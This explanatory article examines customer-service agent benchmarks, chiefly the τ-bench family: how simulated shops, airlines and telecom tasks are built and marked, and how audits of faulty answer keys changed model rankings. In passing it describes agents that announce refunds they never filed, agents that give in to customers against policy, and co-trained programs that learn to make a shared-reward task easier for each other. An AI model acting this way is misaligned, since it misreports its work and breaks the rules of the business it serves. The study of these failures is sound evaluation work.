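# Multi-turn tool-use benchmarks for customer-service agents: what task-success scores capture and what they omit

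## How a customer-service test conversation works

Multi-turn tool-use benchmarks for customer-service agents are standardised tests of whether a language model can do the work of a support representative. The model has to talk with a customer over several messages, look up and change records in a company database, and follow the company's written rules. Researchers invent a shop or an airline, fill its database with fictional people and orders, and have a second language model play the customer. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the records are correct. The best-known benchmark is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench" and short for tool, agent and user), which appeared in June 2024.

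In this field, an *agent* is a language model that converses with a customer and can also act by making *tool calls*. A tool call is a structured request, such as cancelling the reservation with a given number, that the program around the model carries out on the company's records. Tool calls that only look something up are *read actions*, and those that change the database are *write actions*. A chatbot without tools can explain how refunds work, but an agent can also issue a refund and could mistakenly send it to the wrong person.

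### What earlier tests left out

Customers rarely start by giving all the information the company needs. They leave out order numbers, ask for two things at once or want something the rules forbid, and the agent has to ask questions to find this out. Earlier tests mostly did not require the agent to ask such questions.

Single-request tests of tool calling need no conversation because the request contains all the information. The best-known example is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. In its basic form, a model receives a request and descriptions of the available functions, and has to write the correct call. A refund request, for example, would name the item, the order and the card, and the model would only have to put each into the right argument. The checker parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function name from the arguments, and compares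 these with the expected ones. No function has to run, so the method extends easily to thousands of functions. BFCL also has multi-step tests, in which earlier calls affect later ones, so the contrast with a customer-service conversation applies only to its single-request tests.

Research on dialogue used many multi-turn conversations, but their text was fixed in advance. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) collected 10,438 written conversations between people who played a tourist and people who played a clerk with a database of hotels, restaurants and trains. To test a system on these conversations, researchers usually fed it the recorded tourist's lines in order, regardless of how the system replied.

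*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what goes wrong when a test replays a recorded tourist's lines. The tourist wants Indian food. In the recording, the clerk asked about the price range, and the tourist answered, "Expensive would be great." A system under test might just as sensibly ask which part of town the tourist prefers, but it gets the same answer and has to carry on from there. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a simulator to play the tourist and respond to what the system had written. One dialogue system, MTTOD, succeeded in 85.4% of conversations under replay and 91.0% with the simulator. MTTOD ranked first under replay, but another system, UBAR, ranked first with the simulator.

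It is unclear whether the whole gain corrects an error, because the simulator had learned from the same dialogues as the systems it was testing. When Cheng and colleagues then trained both the simulator and the dialogue system with a reward for each successful conversation, success rose to nearly 98%, but they found signs that this kind of training can harm the quality of the replies. Two programs that share a reward may learn to make the task easier for each other. A live customer removes the mismatch, but the score then depends partly on how that customer behaves.

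The tourist dialogues also had almost no company rules. *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) came closest to the later benchmarks in this respect. It contains 10,042 recorded chats in which one person played a customer of an online shop and another played its representative, working from a manual of guidelines. If a customer asks for a refund, for example, the representative has to validate the purchase first and may grant the refund only if the returns policy allows it. The manual was hard to learn even for people. About one in five of the crowd workers who took a 20-question exam to qualify as representatives passed. The best models reached 31.9% accuracy on the resulting test, compared with 82.7% for humans. This test, too, used recorded chats, so the customer could not react when a model predicted the next action or picked the next reply.

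*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) combines the missing pieces in one test: a customer who responds, a database that the agent can change, and a written policy that may forbid what the customer wants. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the first experiments, passed fewer than half of the tasks.

### The parts, and who can see them

Researchers call each simulated business a *domain*. Each domain has a *database*, which in the retail domain holds customers, products and orders. The agent can't see the whole database and works through a fixed set of *tools*, such as one that fetches the details of an order and another that files a return. The agent also receives the *policy*, a document with the company's rules. The retail policy includes rules on how to verify the customer's identity, which orders the customer can still change, and what the agent must confirm before it acts.

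The agent talks to a *simulated customer*, a language model with hidden instructions about whom to play, what that person wants and how they behave. A *task* is one test case. It consists of the hidden instructions, a starting database state and an *answer key*, which records the correct final database state and any facts the agent must tell the customer. A *trial* is one run of a task, from the first message to the mark. *Marking* is automatic. In τ-bench, a trial passes if the final database matches the answer key and the agent's replies include the required facts.

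In the retail and airline domains, the two parties to the conversation see the following.

| | Agent | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Yes | No |
| Database | Only what its tools return | No |
| Hidden instructions | No | Yes |
| Messages in the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's tool calls and their results | Yes | No |
| Answer key | No | No |

The simulated customer learns of the agent's actions only from what the agent writes, as Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *τ²-Bench*. If the agent announces a refund that it never filed, the customer can't tell and may well say thank you and leave. Only the comparison with the answer key reveals the omission.

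An answer key also requires a single correct outcome, which limits what the customer can do. Real shoppers change their minds or let someone talk them into store credit. Barres and colleagues describe the instructions in τ-bench as carefully written so that one path leads to a solution. In practice, the task writer has to settle the customer's choices in advance, including those the customer will face only if the agent discovers a problem.

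### One task from start to finish

One of the retail tasks gives a fictional customer, Mei Davis, a few sentences of hidden instructions. She lives in postcode 80217 and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, each for the cheapest version. She is to mention the return and the exchange together. If she can have only one of them, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know the saving for both. She is in debt, sad today, and very brief.

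The conversation opens with a short message about a bottle, a bed and a chair. Under the retail policy, the agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, before it can act on the message. The agent asks, and the model playing Davis gives the name and postcode from its instructions. The agent can then use these to find her customer record and, through it, her orders.

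The three items belong to the same delivered order, and in this shop a delivered order can go through a return or an exchange, but not both. Once the agent files either request, the order's status changes and the other request is no longer possible. Davis has no way of knowing this, and she will fall back on her second choice only if the agent explains the restriction.

She also needs two numbers to choose. The refund for the bottle is its price in the order, 54.04 dollars. The exchange figure takes more work, because the agent has to look up the available versions of the pet bed and the chair, pick the cheapest of each, and add up the differences from what Davis paid, which total 41.64 dollars. On hearing both figures, the simulated customer should choose the return.

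Before acting, the agent must settle where the refund goes, since the policy allows either the original payment method or a gift card that the customer already has. It must then set out the details of the return and wait for an explicit yes. Only then does it take the conversation's one write action, a return request for one water bottle, with the refund going to her credit card.

The trial passes if the return is the only change to the database and both 54.04 and 41.64 appear somewhere in the agent's replies. An agent that returned the bottle without looking into the exchange would leave the database in the same correct state, because Davis decides against the exchange and it is never recorded. The figure of 41.64 is therefore the only evidence that the agent worked out the alternative.

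An agent can fail the trial in many ways, such as by filing the exchange, mentioning only the refund, or basing its sum on a cheap pet bed that is out of stock. These failures all score the same, although a shop would consider some much more serious than others. Davis's sadness affects only how the simulated customer writes, so a curt agent gets the same mark as a considerate one if both file the same return and quote the same two figures.

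### The τ-bench family and its builder

The original τ-bench had 115 retail tasks like this one and 50 airline tasks, in which customers want to book, change or cancel flights. Its successor, τ²-bench, came out on 10 June 2025, according to a release list kept by Barres, its joint first author. It added a telecom domain for technical support with *dual control*, meaning that the customer also has tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone. Barres and colleagues used a program to generate 2,285 telecom tasks and selected 114 of them for the benchmark.

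The telecom domain also let Barres and colleagues roughly measure how much the conversation adds to the difficulty. They ran the agents once with control of every tool and no customer, and once with a customer whom they had to guide through the repair. Success was around 20 percentage points lower with the customer. A model that can work out the repair may still fail to get a customer to carry it out, and a test without a customer would miss that.

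τ³-bench followed on 18 March 2026. It includes a banking domain, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built around roughly 700 interlinked documents; the agent has to search these for the rules it needs. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement lists two further changes, a version with live spoken conversations and corrections to the existing airline, retail and telecom tasks. A score on "τ-bench retail" can therefore refer to the original tasks or the corrected ones.

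The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), has a model build a complete customer-service agent from a company's records, then tests that agent on simulated customers. In its September 2026 *Hyper-τ-bench* announcement, Sierra calls the original question, whether a model can be a reliable service agent, "table stakes now".

Sierra, a company whose business is customer-service agents, developed all four benchmarks, with co-authors from universities such as Princeton and Toronto on several of the papers. According to Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), a funding announcement of 23 November, the company has passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue and is raising money at a $30 billion valuation. It charges clients by outcome, such as "a problem resolved" or an insurance claim paid.

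This background probably helps the benchmarks in one respect, because Sierra sees a great deal of real customer service and says that this experience shaped τ³-bench. It also gives the company a stake in the results. Sierra sells everything around the model, so it has some reason to like a test on which a bare model does badly. It also bills for completed outcomes, which are what the test counts. None of this shows that the tasks are biased. The code and data are public, and Sierra credits outsiders, including Amazon and Anthropic, with many of the corrections in τ³-bench.

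If a developer reports that its agent passes 80% of the tasks, then four out of five trial conversations ended with the result in the answer key. The papers write this average over trials as pass^1. A stricter figure, pass^k, measures how often an agent passes the same task in all k of k trials. The 80% score alone does not support the broader conclusions most readers will draw from it. They may conclude that four out of five real customers would get what they are entitled to, that the agent broke the company's rules in at most a fifth of its conversations, or that it is better than a rival at 75%. Each of these conclusions needs other evidence, such as how closely the invented shop resembles a real one, whether the answer keys are right, how the simulated customer behaves, and how many tasks there are.

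## The simulated business: databases, tools and rules

Yao and colleagues designed the shop that sold Mei Davis her water bottle, and they kept it as simple as they could. They wrote the database schemas, tools and policies for retail and airline by hand. A schema defines which kinds of record exist and which fields each record has. The airline's schema covers users, flights and reservations. They had GPT-4 write code to generate records of fictional people, orders and flights, and they corrected the results manually.

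A program that generates records can keep them consistent with one another even when some details are unrealistic. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces an airline trial whose customer, Sofia Kim, is a silver member from Houston with three gift cards and a travel certificate. One of her reservations takes two passengers from Orlando to Charlotte in business class by way of Boston, a detour of more than a thousand miles that only a person would find odd. A marking program would notice an error in the payment, but the fares of 523 and 501 dollars per person add up to exactly the 2,048 dollars recorded for two people.

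Barres and colleagues left much more of the work to language models when they added telecom. A model drafted a requirements document, then the functions, a mock database and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether each function behaves as intended. The researchers corrected the code until every test passed. In retail and airline the rules were written before the tasks, but a model drafted the telecom policy from the finished tasks and their solutions. The agent's troubleshooting manual therefore covers the faults in the test, while a real support manual may not cover every fault that customers report.

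| | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 4 customers, 9 lines, 5 plans |
| Agent's write tools | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent's read tools | 6 | 6 | 7 |

These databases are small. A retail user has two orders on average and an airline user four reservations, so once the agent has found the customer, it can look up all their purchases in a few tool calls. In telecom, where the customer also has tools, much of the difficulty comes from the customer's phone rather than the company's records.

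### One tool, line by line

The exchange that Davis decided against would have gone through a single function. The agent supplies an order number, a list of items to send back, a list of replacements in matching sequence, and a payment method. The function then works through these steps:

1. It looks up the order and returns an error if the number does not exist.
2. It returns an error unless the order's status is "delivered".
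3. It checks that the order contains each item on the first list, in the quantity requested.
4. It checks that the two lists have the same length.
5. For each pair, it checks that the replacement is a version of the same product and is available, and adds the price difference to a running total.
6. It checks that the payment method belongs to the customer who placed the order. If it is a gift card, the balance has to cover the total.
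7. It changes the status to "exchange requested" and saves the old items, the new items, the payment method and the price difference in the order.
8. It returns the updated order to the agent.

Nothing else happens, so no parcel ships, and the stock counts and the gift card balance stay the same. The function also sorts each list of items before saving it, so two agents who enter the same items in a different order leave identical records. Sorting makes the databases easier for a program to compare, but it loses the record of which replacement goes with which return, which a warehouse would want to know.

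Steps 2 and 7 together enforce the rule that kept Davis from having both a return and an exchange. The return tool checks and changes the status in the same way, so an agent that overlooks the rule and attempts both gets an error message.

Other rules in the retail policy have no counterpart in the function:

| Retail rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| The order must be delivered | Code |
| The replacement must be an available version of the same product | Code |
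| A gift card must cover the price difference | Code |
| One return or exchange per order | Code, through the status |
| Verify the customer by email, or by name and postcode | Agent alone |
| Refuse requests about another customer's orders | Agent alone |
| List the details and obtain an explicit yes | Agent alone |
| Remind the customer to name every item for exchange | Agent alone |

An agent that skipped the identity check and never asked for confirmation could still call the function successfully on a stranger's order.

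The airline domain leaves more rule enforcement to the agent than the retail domain does. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) counts 32 validation checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools. Retail has four statuses that block further action on a record, and the airline has one. The airline policy includes warnings that the tools do not check the rules on flight changes and cancellations. A customer may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if travel insurance covers the reason. The cancellation tool checks none of these conditions, so if an agent gives in to an upset customer with an ineligible ticket, the cancellation will go through.

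Baggage works similarly. The number of free bags depends on both membership and cabin, and the agent can't infer it from common sense. The agent has to work out how many bags to charge for and enter that number itself, and the tool accepts wrong numbers. A silver member who books economy for two people with five bags gets four free and pays 50 dollars for the fifth. A regular member with the same booking gets two free and pays 150 dollars for the other three.

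### Removing the policy

In 2024 Yao and colleagues tested how much the written rules mattered by deleting the policy from the agent's prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks.

The function above helps explain the retail result. The tools return errors when the agent breaks many of the rules, and the tool descriptions, which stayed in the prompt, repeat some of the others. Much of the rest is ordinary shop practice. The scoring may also have missed violations, because an agent that no longer asks for a yes before a write action loses no marks if the action is the right one. The experiment can't distinguish an agent that kept to unseen rules from one that broke them without affecting its mark. The retail difference is also small, about five of the 115 tasks, and chance could account for some of it.

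The airline drop is too large to dismiss, although rules don't account for all of it. The policy document also contains plain facts, including the simulated date and time. An agent that doesn't know the date can't tell whether a booking is less than 24 hours old, however well it understands the rule. Even so, it is fairly clear that GPT-4o's airline score depended heavily on using the written policy, while its retail score mostly reflected whether it could gather the right details and make the right call. Someone choosing a model for its rule-following should look at the airline score separately, because an average over both domains hides this difference.

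Nobody appears to have published the same test, with the document removed, on a model from 2025 or 2026, and scores have changed a lot since GPT-4o. *XYEval* (2026), a study of how agents respond to misleading suggestions, included a baseline run without them, in which five recent models passed 84% to 90% of airline tasks, 81% to 90% of retail tasks and 88% to 97% of telecom tasks. Models that do this well on airline tasks are presumably applying the airline rules, but the scores alone don't show how much the models depend on having the document.

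Some indirect evidence suggests that the contrast between the domains persists. *PolicyGuide* (2026) gave GPT 5.4 extra guidance that steers it through each workflow in line with the policy. The chance of passing the same task in all four attempts rose from 0.460 to 0.620 in airline and from 0.193 to 0.614 in telecom, but only from 0.596 to 0.614 in retail. The small gain in retail can't be explained by a lack of room for improvement. Still, adding guidance is not the reverse of deleting the policy. When Barres and colleagues earlier rewrote the telecom manual as an explicit workflow, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini improved only slightly in ordinary conversations.

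Two other experiments withheld rules, though neither was a full agent run on τ-bench. In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) trained a small model to judge whether an airline agent's next action should go ahead, be checked further or be blocked. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weighted the three verdicts equally, the model scored 0.60 when given the governing rule, 0.32 with a random other statement from the benchmark and 0.21 with none. The test covered only 15 tasks, and the model had always been given a rule in training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) tested an agent on a different business benchmark with 26 tasks. The agent's success rate was 46.2% with no policies and 78.2% with five. Some of those policies, however, contained warnings about tools that returned server errors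 or malformed data, so part of the gain came from avoiding broken software.

Simply repeating the experiment today would also give results that are harder to interpret, because the τ-bench policies and code have been public since 2024 and a recent model may have been trained on them. If removing the policy barely changed the model's score, it might have memorized the baggage allowances. Changing the allowances and checking whether the agent follows the new ones would be more informative.

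### What a real back office adds

The exchange function finishes everything in one step. Documentation for commercial shop software describes several stages, each of which can go wrong after the agent has told the customer that everything is settled. Oracle's *Exchange products* divides an exchange into a request, acceptance of the returned item, and processing, and warns that an item may have become unavailable since the customer ordered it. fabric's *Order Exchange* treats an exchange as a return plus a new shipment, and the shop has to refund the customer if it has processed the return but can't ship the replacement. Shopify's *Reading exchange data for integrations* explains how to copy exchanges into outside order systems, manage the new shipments and reconcile the payments.

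No time passes in the simulated shop and airline. The agent promises a refund in five to seven business days, but the simulation ends long before then, so no customer calls a week later because the money never came. Customers also don't come back the next day to undo an exchange, and the shop has no tool for withdrawing one. Tools answer immediately, and a call either succeeds or returns an error and changes nothing. In a real system, the connection may drop after the card payment has gone through, leaving the agent unsure whether to try again. Optoro's *Exchange Orders (1.0.0)* requires shops to prepare for such failures by making their systems idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has the same effect as a single one.

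The simulated company also has no colleagues who edit an order while the agent is talking to the customer, and no nightly program that reprices the stock. Its database doesn't contain misspelt surnames or two half-complete records for the same person. The tools place no limit on how much the agent can refund and never require a supervisor's approval. Oracle's documentation specifies that exchanges need no such approval, which suggests that some other actions are restricted.

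### Rules that leave one right answer

Some rules that look strange make the answer key easier to write. In retail, an agent may change the items in a pending order only once, after which the order's status blocks any further modification or cancellation. Optoro has a similar limit, permitting only one exchange order per original order. If customers could swap a lamp, change their minds about the colour and then swap a chair, agents could reach the same result through several sequences of calls, with different payment records. With a single permitted change, the task writer needs to record only one call containing the complete list of items.

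Other rules also remove choices. The shop lets customers cancel a pending order only if they no longer need it or ordered it by mistake. An airline customer who qualifies for compensation for a delay gets 50 dollars per passenger. A human representative might offer 40 dollars or 75, depending on how bad the delay was and how much the airline wants to keep the customer. If the agent had that kind of discretion, the task writer would have to accept a range of outcomes or choose one arbitrarily.

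The one-change rule also makes the tasks harder. An agent that submits the first item before asking about others locks the order and can't fix the mistake. A real representative could often cancel the request and file a new one. So the retail score partly measures whether an agent gets the full list before taking an irreversible step. That is a useful habit, but irreversible steps are probably more common in the simulated shop than in most real ones.

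The designers did not remove every ambiguity. Cao found 15 passages in the airline policy that can be read more than one way, and two in the retail policy, where the tools prevent both from affecting the outcome. Real policies can be much more ambiguous. *DRIP-R* (2026) built a retail benchmark around ambiguous real-world policies. Adding a clarification to 80 of its scenarios raised scores in 14 of 16 combinations of model and quality measure. Unclear rules are evidently a separate source of difficulty, which τ-bench tried to exclude.

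### What the simplicity buys, and what it costs

A strong argument for building the business this way is that it makes failures easier to diagnose. When an agent in a live shop fails to complete an exchange, the stock system may have timed out, a colleague may have changed the order, the customer's record may have been wrong, or the agent may have made a mistake. An investigator would need logs from several systems to find out which. In the simulated shop, only the last of these can happen. The simulated customer and the answer key can still be at fault, but a researcher can check both by reading the conversation alongside the task.

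Every trial of a task also starts from the same records at the same simulated moment, so a researcher can change one thing and attribute the difference in scores to it. The policy-removal experiment depended on this, because in a live business the requests, stock and staff would have differed between the two conditions. Researchers can add a complication, such as a tool that fails, and measure its effect on its own.

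Marking costs almost nothing because a program can compare two small databases without a human judge. Barres and colleagues put the cost of running every task in all three domains once at about 40 dollars, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. The customers are fictional, so anyone can publish the records and repeat the test without exposing private data. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used the retail and airline domains partly because they separate read tools from write tools, which lets a program identify exactly when an agent commits to a change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites the explicit rules as a reason for choosing the benchmark, because they make violations measurable.

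The simplicity also made the early results more convincing. When GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the airline trials in 2024, slow servers and messy records could not have been the cause. An agent that struggles in such an orderly company will probably struggle in a disorderly one. Success in the orderly company is much weaker evidence that an agent will succeed elsewhere, and this matters most to readers now that leading models pass well over 80% of the airline tasks.

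No trial includes a payment that goes through just before the connection drops, so a high score can't show whether an agent would notice one. It also can't show that the agent will cope with a long rulebook. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* describes the τ-bench tasks as "not highly complex", with typically one or two workflow specifications in each policy document. *DeonticBench* (2026) contains 6,232 problems on long rule documents, including tax law and airline baggage policies, and leading models remained weak on its difficult subsets. A τ-bench score also doesn't cover rules that change after an agent is deployed, so *PolicyBank* (2026) had to extend the retail and airline tasks to test that.

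Low airline scores can also make agents look more dangerous than they would be at a real airline, which would very likely build most of the missing check into its cancellation tool. The database already records the booking time, flight status and cabin class, which cover three of the four grounds for cancellation, so this would take only a few lines of code. Only the insurance ground depends on something the customer has to explain. With the check in place, an agent that misjudged a cancellation would usually get an error message, as it does in the shop, and the customer would keep the ticket.

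## How tasks are written, and the errors found in them

A benchmark that grades agents by comparing the final database with an answer key needs tasks with only one correct result. If a customer would be happy with either of two lamps but the answer key lists only one, an agent that picks the other fails even though the customer got what they wanted. The simulated shop's rules remove some of these choices, and the task writer has to remove the rest through the customer's hidden instructions.

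### Instructions that lead to one outcome

In a retail task that Barres and colleagues reproduce, the writer had to predict each refusal and decide in advance what the customer would do next. The customer, Ivan Hernandez, wants to know when an order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the agent can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, with the refund on a gift card. If that is impossible too, he wants to leave the order unchanged.

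Under the retail policy, the agent can't remove a single item from a pending order, and refunds for cancelled orders go back to the original payment method. Unless Hernandez paid with a gift card, the right outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent could also reach by doing nothing.

Even this careful plan may have a gap, because the policy also lets customers change the payment method of a pending order to a gift card with enough money on it. If Hernandez has such a card, an agent could switch the payment to it and then cancel the order. The policy doesn't clearly forbid this, and Hernandez would get the refund he wanted, but the final database would not match a key that contains no changes.

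Yao and colleagues drafted instructions for each task, had a GPT-4-turbo agent attempt it, then read the conversation and reworded whatever was unclear. They repeated this until they believed the instructions allowed only one outcome. They concede that refining the tasks with one model may have biased the benchmark towards it.

An ambiguous sentence would have gone unnoticed if GPT-4-turbo always interpreted it as the writer intended. A different model might interpret it differently and be marked as failing the task.

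The method also works best when failures are rare enough to look suspicious. At first, even GPT-4o usually failed in airline conversations, so the writers had little reason to suspect the answer key when one failed. This may partly explain why auditors later found proportionally more errors in airline than in retail.

Barres and colleagues reviewed the retail and airline tasks again for τ²-bench. They divided each customer's instructions into the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, and how to behave. They then simulated each task. If the agent or the simulated customer made a mistake that would have ended the conversation early, a reviewer could correct it and see the rest of the task. The reviewers looked for instructions with too little or too much detail, and for tasks with more than one solution.

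### Telecom tasks built from small faults

For the new telecom domain, Barres and colleagues replaced much of this manual work with a program. They defined a set of small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode, and wrote three kinds of function for each. *Initialisation functions* create the fault in the company's database or on the customer's simulated phone. *Solution functions* are the tool calls that repair it. *Assertion functions* test whether the repair worked.

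The faults fall into 15 groups, and a group holds faults that can't or needn't occur together. To make a task, the program picks at most one fault from each group and joins their functions into one sequence. A customer called John Smith, whose phone shows "No Service", gets two faults at once:

| Part of the task | What the functions do |
|---|---|
| Initialisation | Enter Smith's name and number, switch airplane mode on, unseat the SIM card |
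| Solution | Switch airplane mode off, reseat the SIM card (Smith has to do both) |
| Assertion | Check that the phone's service status is "connected" |

In a sample conversation, the agent asks Smith to check the phone, and he reports that airplane mode is on. He switches it off, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and has Smith take it out and put it back, which restores the signal.

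Before a task enters the collection, the program creates the faults, applies the recorded solution and runs the assertions. It also confirms that the problem persists until the last step of the solution. In Smith's case, switching off airplane mode must not restore the signal by itself. These checks show that the task can be solved and that the recorded solution has no unnecessary steps. Nobody had used a program to check this for the handwritten retail and airline keys. The telecom tasks also don't require a particular route, because any repair that ends with a connected phone satisfies the assertion.

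The check covers only the phone and the database. It can't show that the written policy would lead an agent to the solution, or that the simulated customer will cooperate. Sierra lists telecom among the domains whose tasks it corrected for τ³-bench, so the check evidently missed some problems.

The 2,285 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests. Just eleven faults that can each be present or absent would give 2,048 combinations. All the customers call for one of three reasons: they have no service, their mobile data doesn't work, or they can't send picture messages. None of them calls to dispute a bill or switch to a competitor.

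Barres and colleagues chose the 114 benchmark tasks to balance the three reasons and the number of faults per task, which ranges from two to nine. The tasks contain 485 faults, an average of just over four each. Since a task can take only one fault from a group, the average group appears in about 32 of the 114 tasks. An agent that explains one kind of repair badly may therefore fail many tasks for the same reason, and another combination of faults tests little that is new once an agent has mastered every repair.

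Recombination makes tasks harder. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini passed fewer tasks as the number of required actions grew, and almost none with more than seven. Smith's two faults also interact realistically, because the first repair seems to achieve nothing, so the agent has to keep looking. The generator works well for producing longer problems, but a person still has to invent each new kind.

### An audit of the answer keys

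In *SABER*, published in December 2025, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon manually reviewed every airline and retail task. The paper is mainly about a safeguard for agents, but they needed a benchmark they could trust to test it. They concluded that errors in the tasks limited scores to roughly 70% in airline and 92% in retail. They also judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail.

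In one kind of underspecified task, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. A careful agent will ask which card to use, but the simulated customer's instructions don't specify one, so the agent may pass one trial and fail the next without doing anything differently.

Some answer keys were simply wrong. Cuadron and colleagues give one example from each domain:

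| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the policy | An exchange must be for a different version of the same product | A customer with a delayed flight can receive a certificate only after changing or cancelling the reservation |
| Original key | In order #W2890441, exchange item 8069050545 for item 8069050545, using credit_card_1061405 | Look up the customer, then send ethan_martin_2396 a certificate for $150 |
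| Corrected key | In order #W2890441, exchange item 8069050545 for item 3609437808, using credit_card_1061405 | Look up the customer and reservation M61CQM, and change nothing |

The retail example is another task about Mei Davis's order, and the original key exchanges an item for itself. Running the key as code would not have exposed the mistake, because the exchange function checks only that the replacement is an available version of the same product. Real shops often replace a damaged item with an identical one, and the task writer may have had something like that in mind. But the agent has to follow the written policy, which doesn't allow it.

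The airline mistake is worse for scoring because an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. The customer doesn't want to change or cancel the reservation, so the policy rules out the 150-dollar certificate that the task required.

In other airline answer keys, the agent charged for two bags that should have been free, or took a payment from the wrong gift card. In one, it booked tickets for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson when the instructions called for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson. Clerical errors like these are common in large sets of records typed by hand.

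With a ceiling of 70%, a perfect agent would fail about 15 of the 50 airline tasks, and with a ceiling of 92%, about nine of the 115 retail tasks. An agent can score above these ceilings by making the same mistakes as the answer key on faulty tasks. But the XYEval baseline of 84% to 90% in airline is so far above 70% that those models probably ran on corrected tasks.

Cuadron and colleagues write that the errors persisted in τ²-bench because nobody had updated the two older domains. This is hard to reconcile with the review that Barres and colleagues describe. The review may have improved the wording of the instructions but left many of the faulty keys in place.

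### What the corrections did to the scores

Cuadron and colleagues released their revised tasks as *τ-bench Verified* and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs:

| | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

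GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. It scored slightly below Qwen3-Thinking on the original tasks and 20 points above it on the corrected ones, so the task errors clearly did not affect every model equally. The change in the order of the top two models in retail means much less, since a one-point gap could easily be chance.

One possible explanation is that GPT-5 followed the policy more literally than the other two and so lost more marks where the key contradicted it. The experiment doesn't test this. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong keys, because the auditors added detail to many customers' instructions. A task is easier as well as fairer when the customer can say which credit card to use, so some of GPT-5's 33.6-point gain probably came from the added detail.

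The errors also distorted the test of the safeguard. SABER has the agent confirm each write action with the customer and reminds it of the important rules beforehand. This raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. That result contradicts Cuadron and colleagues' statement that the gains were consistently larger on the corrected benchmark, although the statement holds for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Thinking in airline. A developer who had tested the safeguard only with GPT-5 on the original tasks would have greatly overestimated its value.

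### Corrections that are open to argument

To replace an answer key, an auditor has to decide what the policy requires, and some of the decisions in τ-bench Verified are debatable.

In the clearest case, a customer called Raj Sanchez says that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the original key, the agent looks up the customer and the reservation but cancels nothing. The audit changed the key so that the agent cancels, but the airline's grounds for cancellation do not include an earlier phone call. The original writer may well have meant the claim as a trap. If so, the corrected key rewards the agent for accepting a false claim it was meant to resist.

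In another task, the customer wants to cancel a reservation that the rules don't allow them to cancel as it stands. In the corrected answer key, the agent upgrades the ticket to business class so the customer can cancel it. People could reasonably disagree about whether an agent should help a customer get around the restriction this way.

Two further corrections allow several answers where the original allowed one. For a new booking for three passengers, the corrected key accepts zero, three, six or nine bags, on the grounds that the policy permits all of them. But a customer would probably not be equally happy with nine bags and with none.

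Accepting several answers makes more sense for the two cancellation reasons the retail shop recognises. If the customer's instructions don't settle which reason applies, an answer key that accepts only one fails agents arbitrarily. Cuadron and colleagues changed such keys to accept both. This is a sensible way to handle a task without a unique outcome, but someone must list every acceptable outcome beforehand.

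Many other corrections would not have changed any scores, because the original and corrected versions lead to the same final database. Examples include letting the agent cancel two unrelated orders in either sequence and removing an unnecessary calculation from the answer key. The audit lists 24 airline tasks, well above the 15 or so that the 70% ceiling implies, so the number of corrected tasks overstates how many were unfair to a competent agent.

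### Repairing tasks or dropping them

Sierra repaired the tasks, making more than 75 fixes based on the Amazon audit, according to its README for the τ³-bench code. The fixes removed wrong actions from answer keys, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected constraints that no agent could satisfy, and added instructions for what the customer should do if the agent refuses. The Hernandez task includes a chain of fallbacks for that last purpose.

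The README lists fixes in airline, retail and banking, while Sierra's announcement names airline, retail and telecom. The total is not directly comparable with the audit's figures, because one task can need several fixes. Anthropic also contributed fixes, and its models compete on this benchmark, so it has a stake in the outcome but also good reason to study the tasks its models fail. Since the tasks are public, other developers can object to a correction that favours one model.

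Researchers at Princeton removed the doubtful tasks instead of correcting them. According to their *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline domain, they kept 26 of the 50 tasks and use only these for their main results. They excluded tasks for reasons such as answer keys that contradict the policy, wrong passenger details, vague instructions, and requests that are impossible because the dates have passed. The page links to the Amazon audit, which corrected 24 airline tasks, the same number that Princeton excluded, so the two lists probably overlap heavily.

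The best accuracy is 83.1% on the 26 tasks and 58.8% on Princeton's page, which covers all 50. If the same agents appear on both, the one that scored 83.1% can have passed at most about a third of the trials on the excluded tasks. This much lower but nonzero pass rate suggests that some of the excluded tasks are impossible and that an agent can pass the others with some luck.

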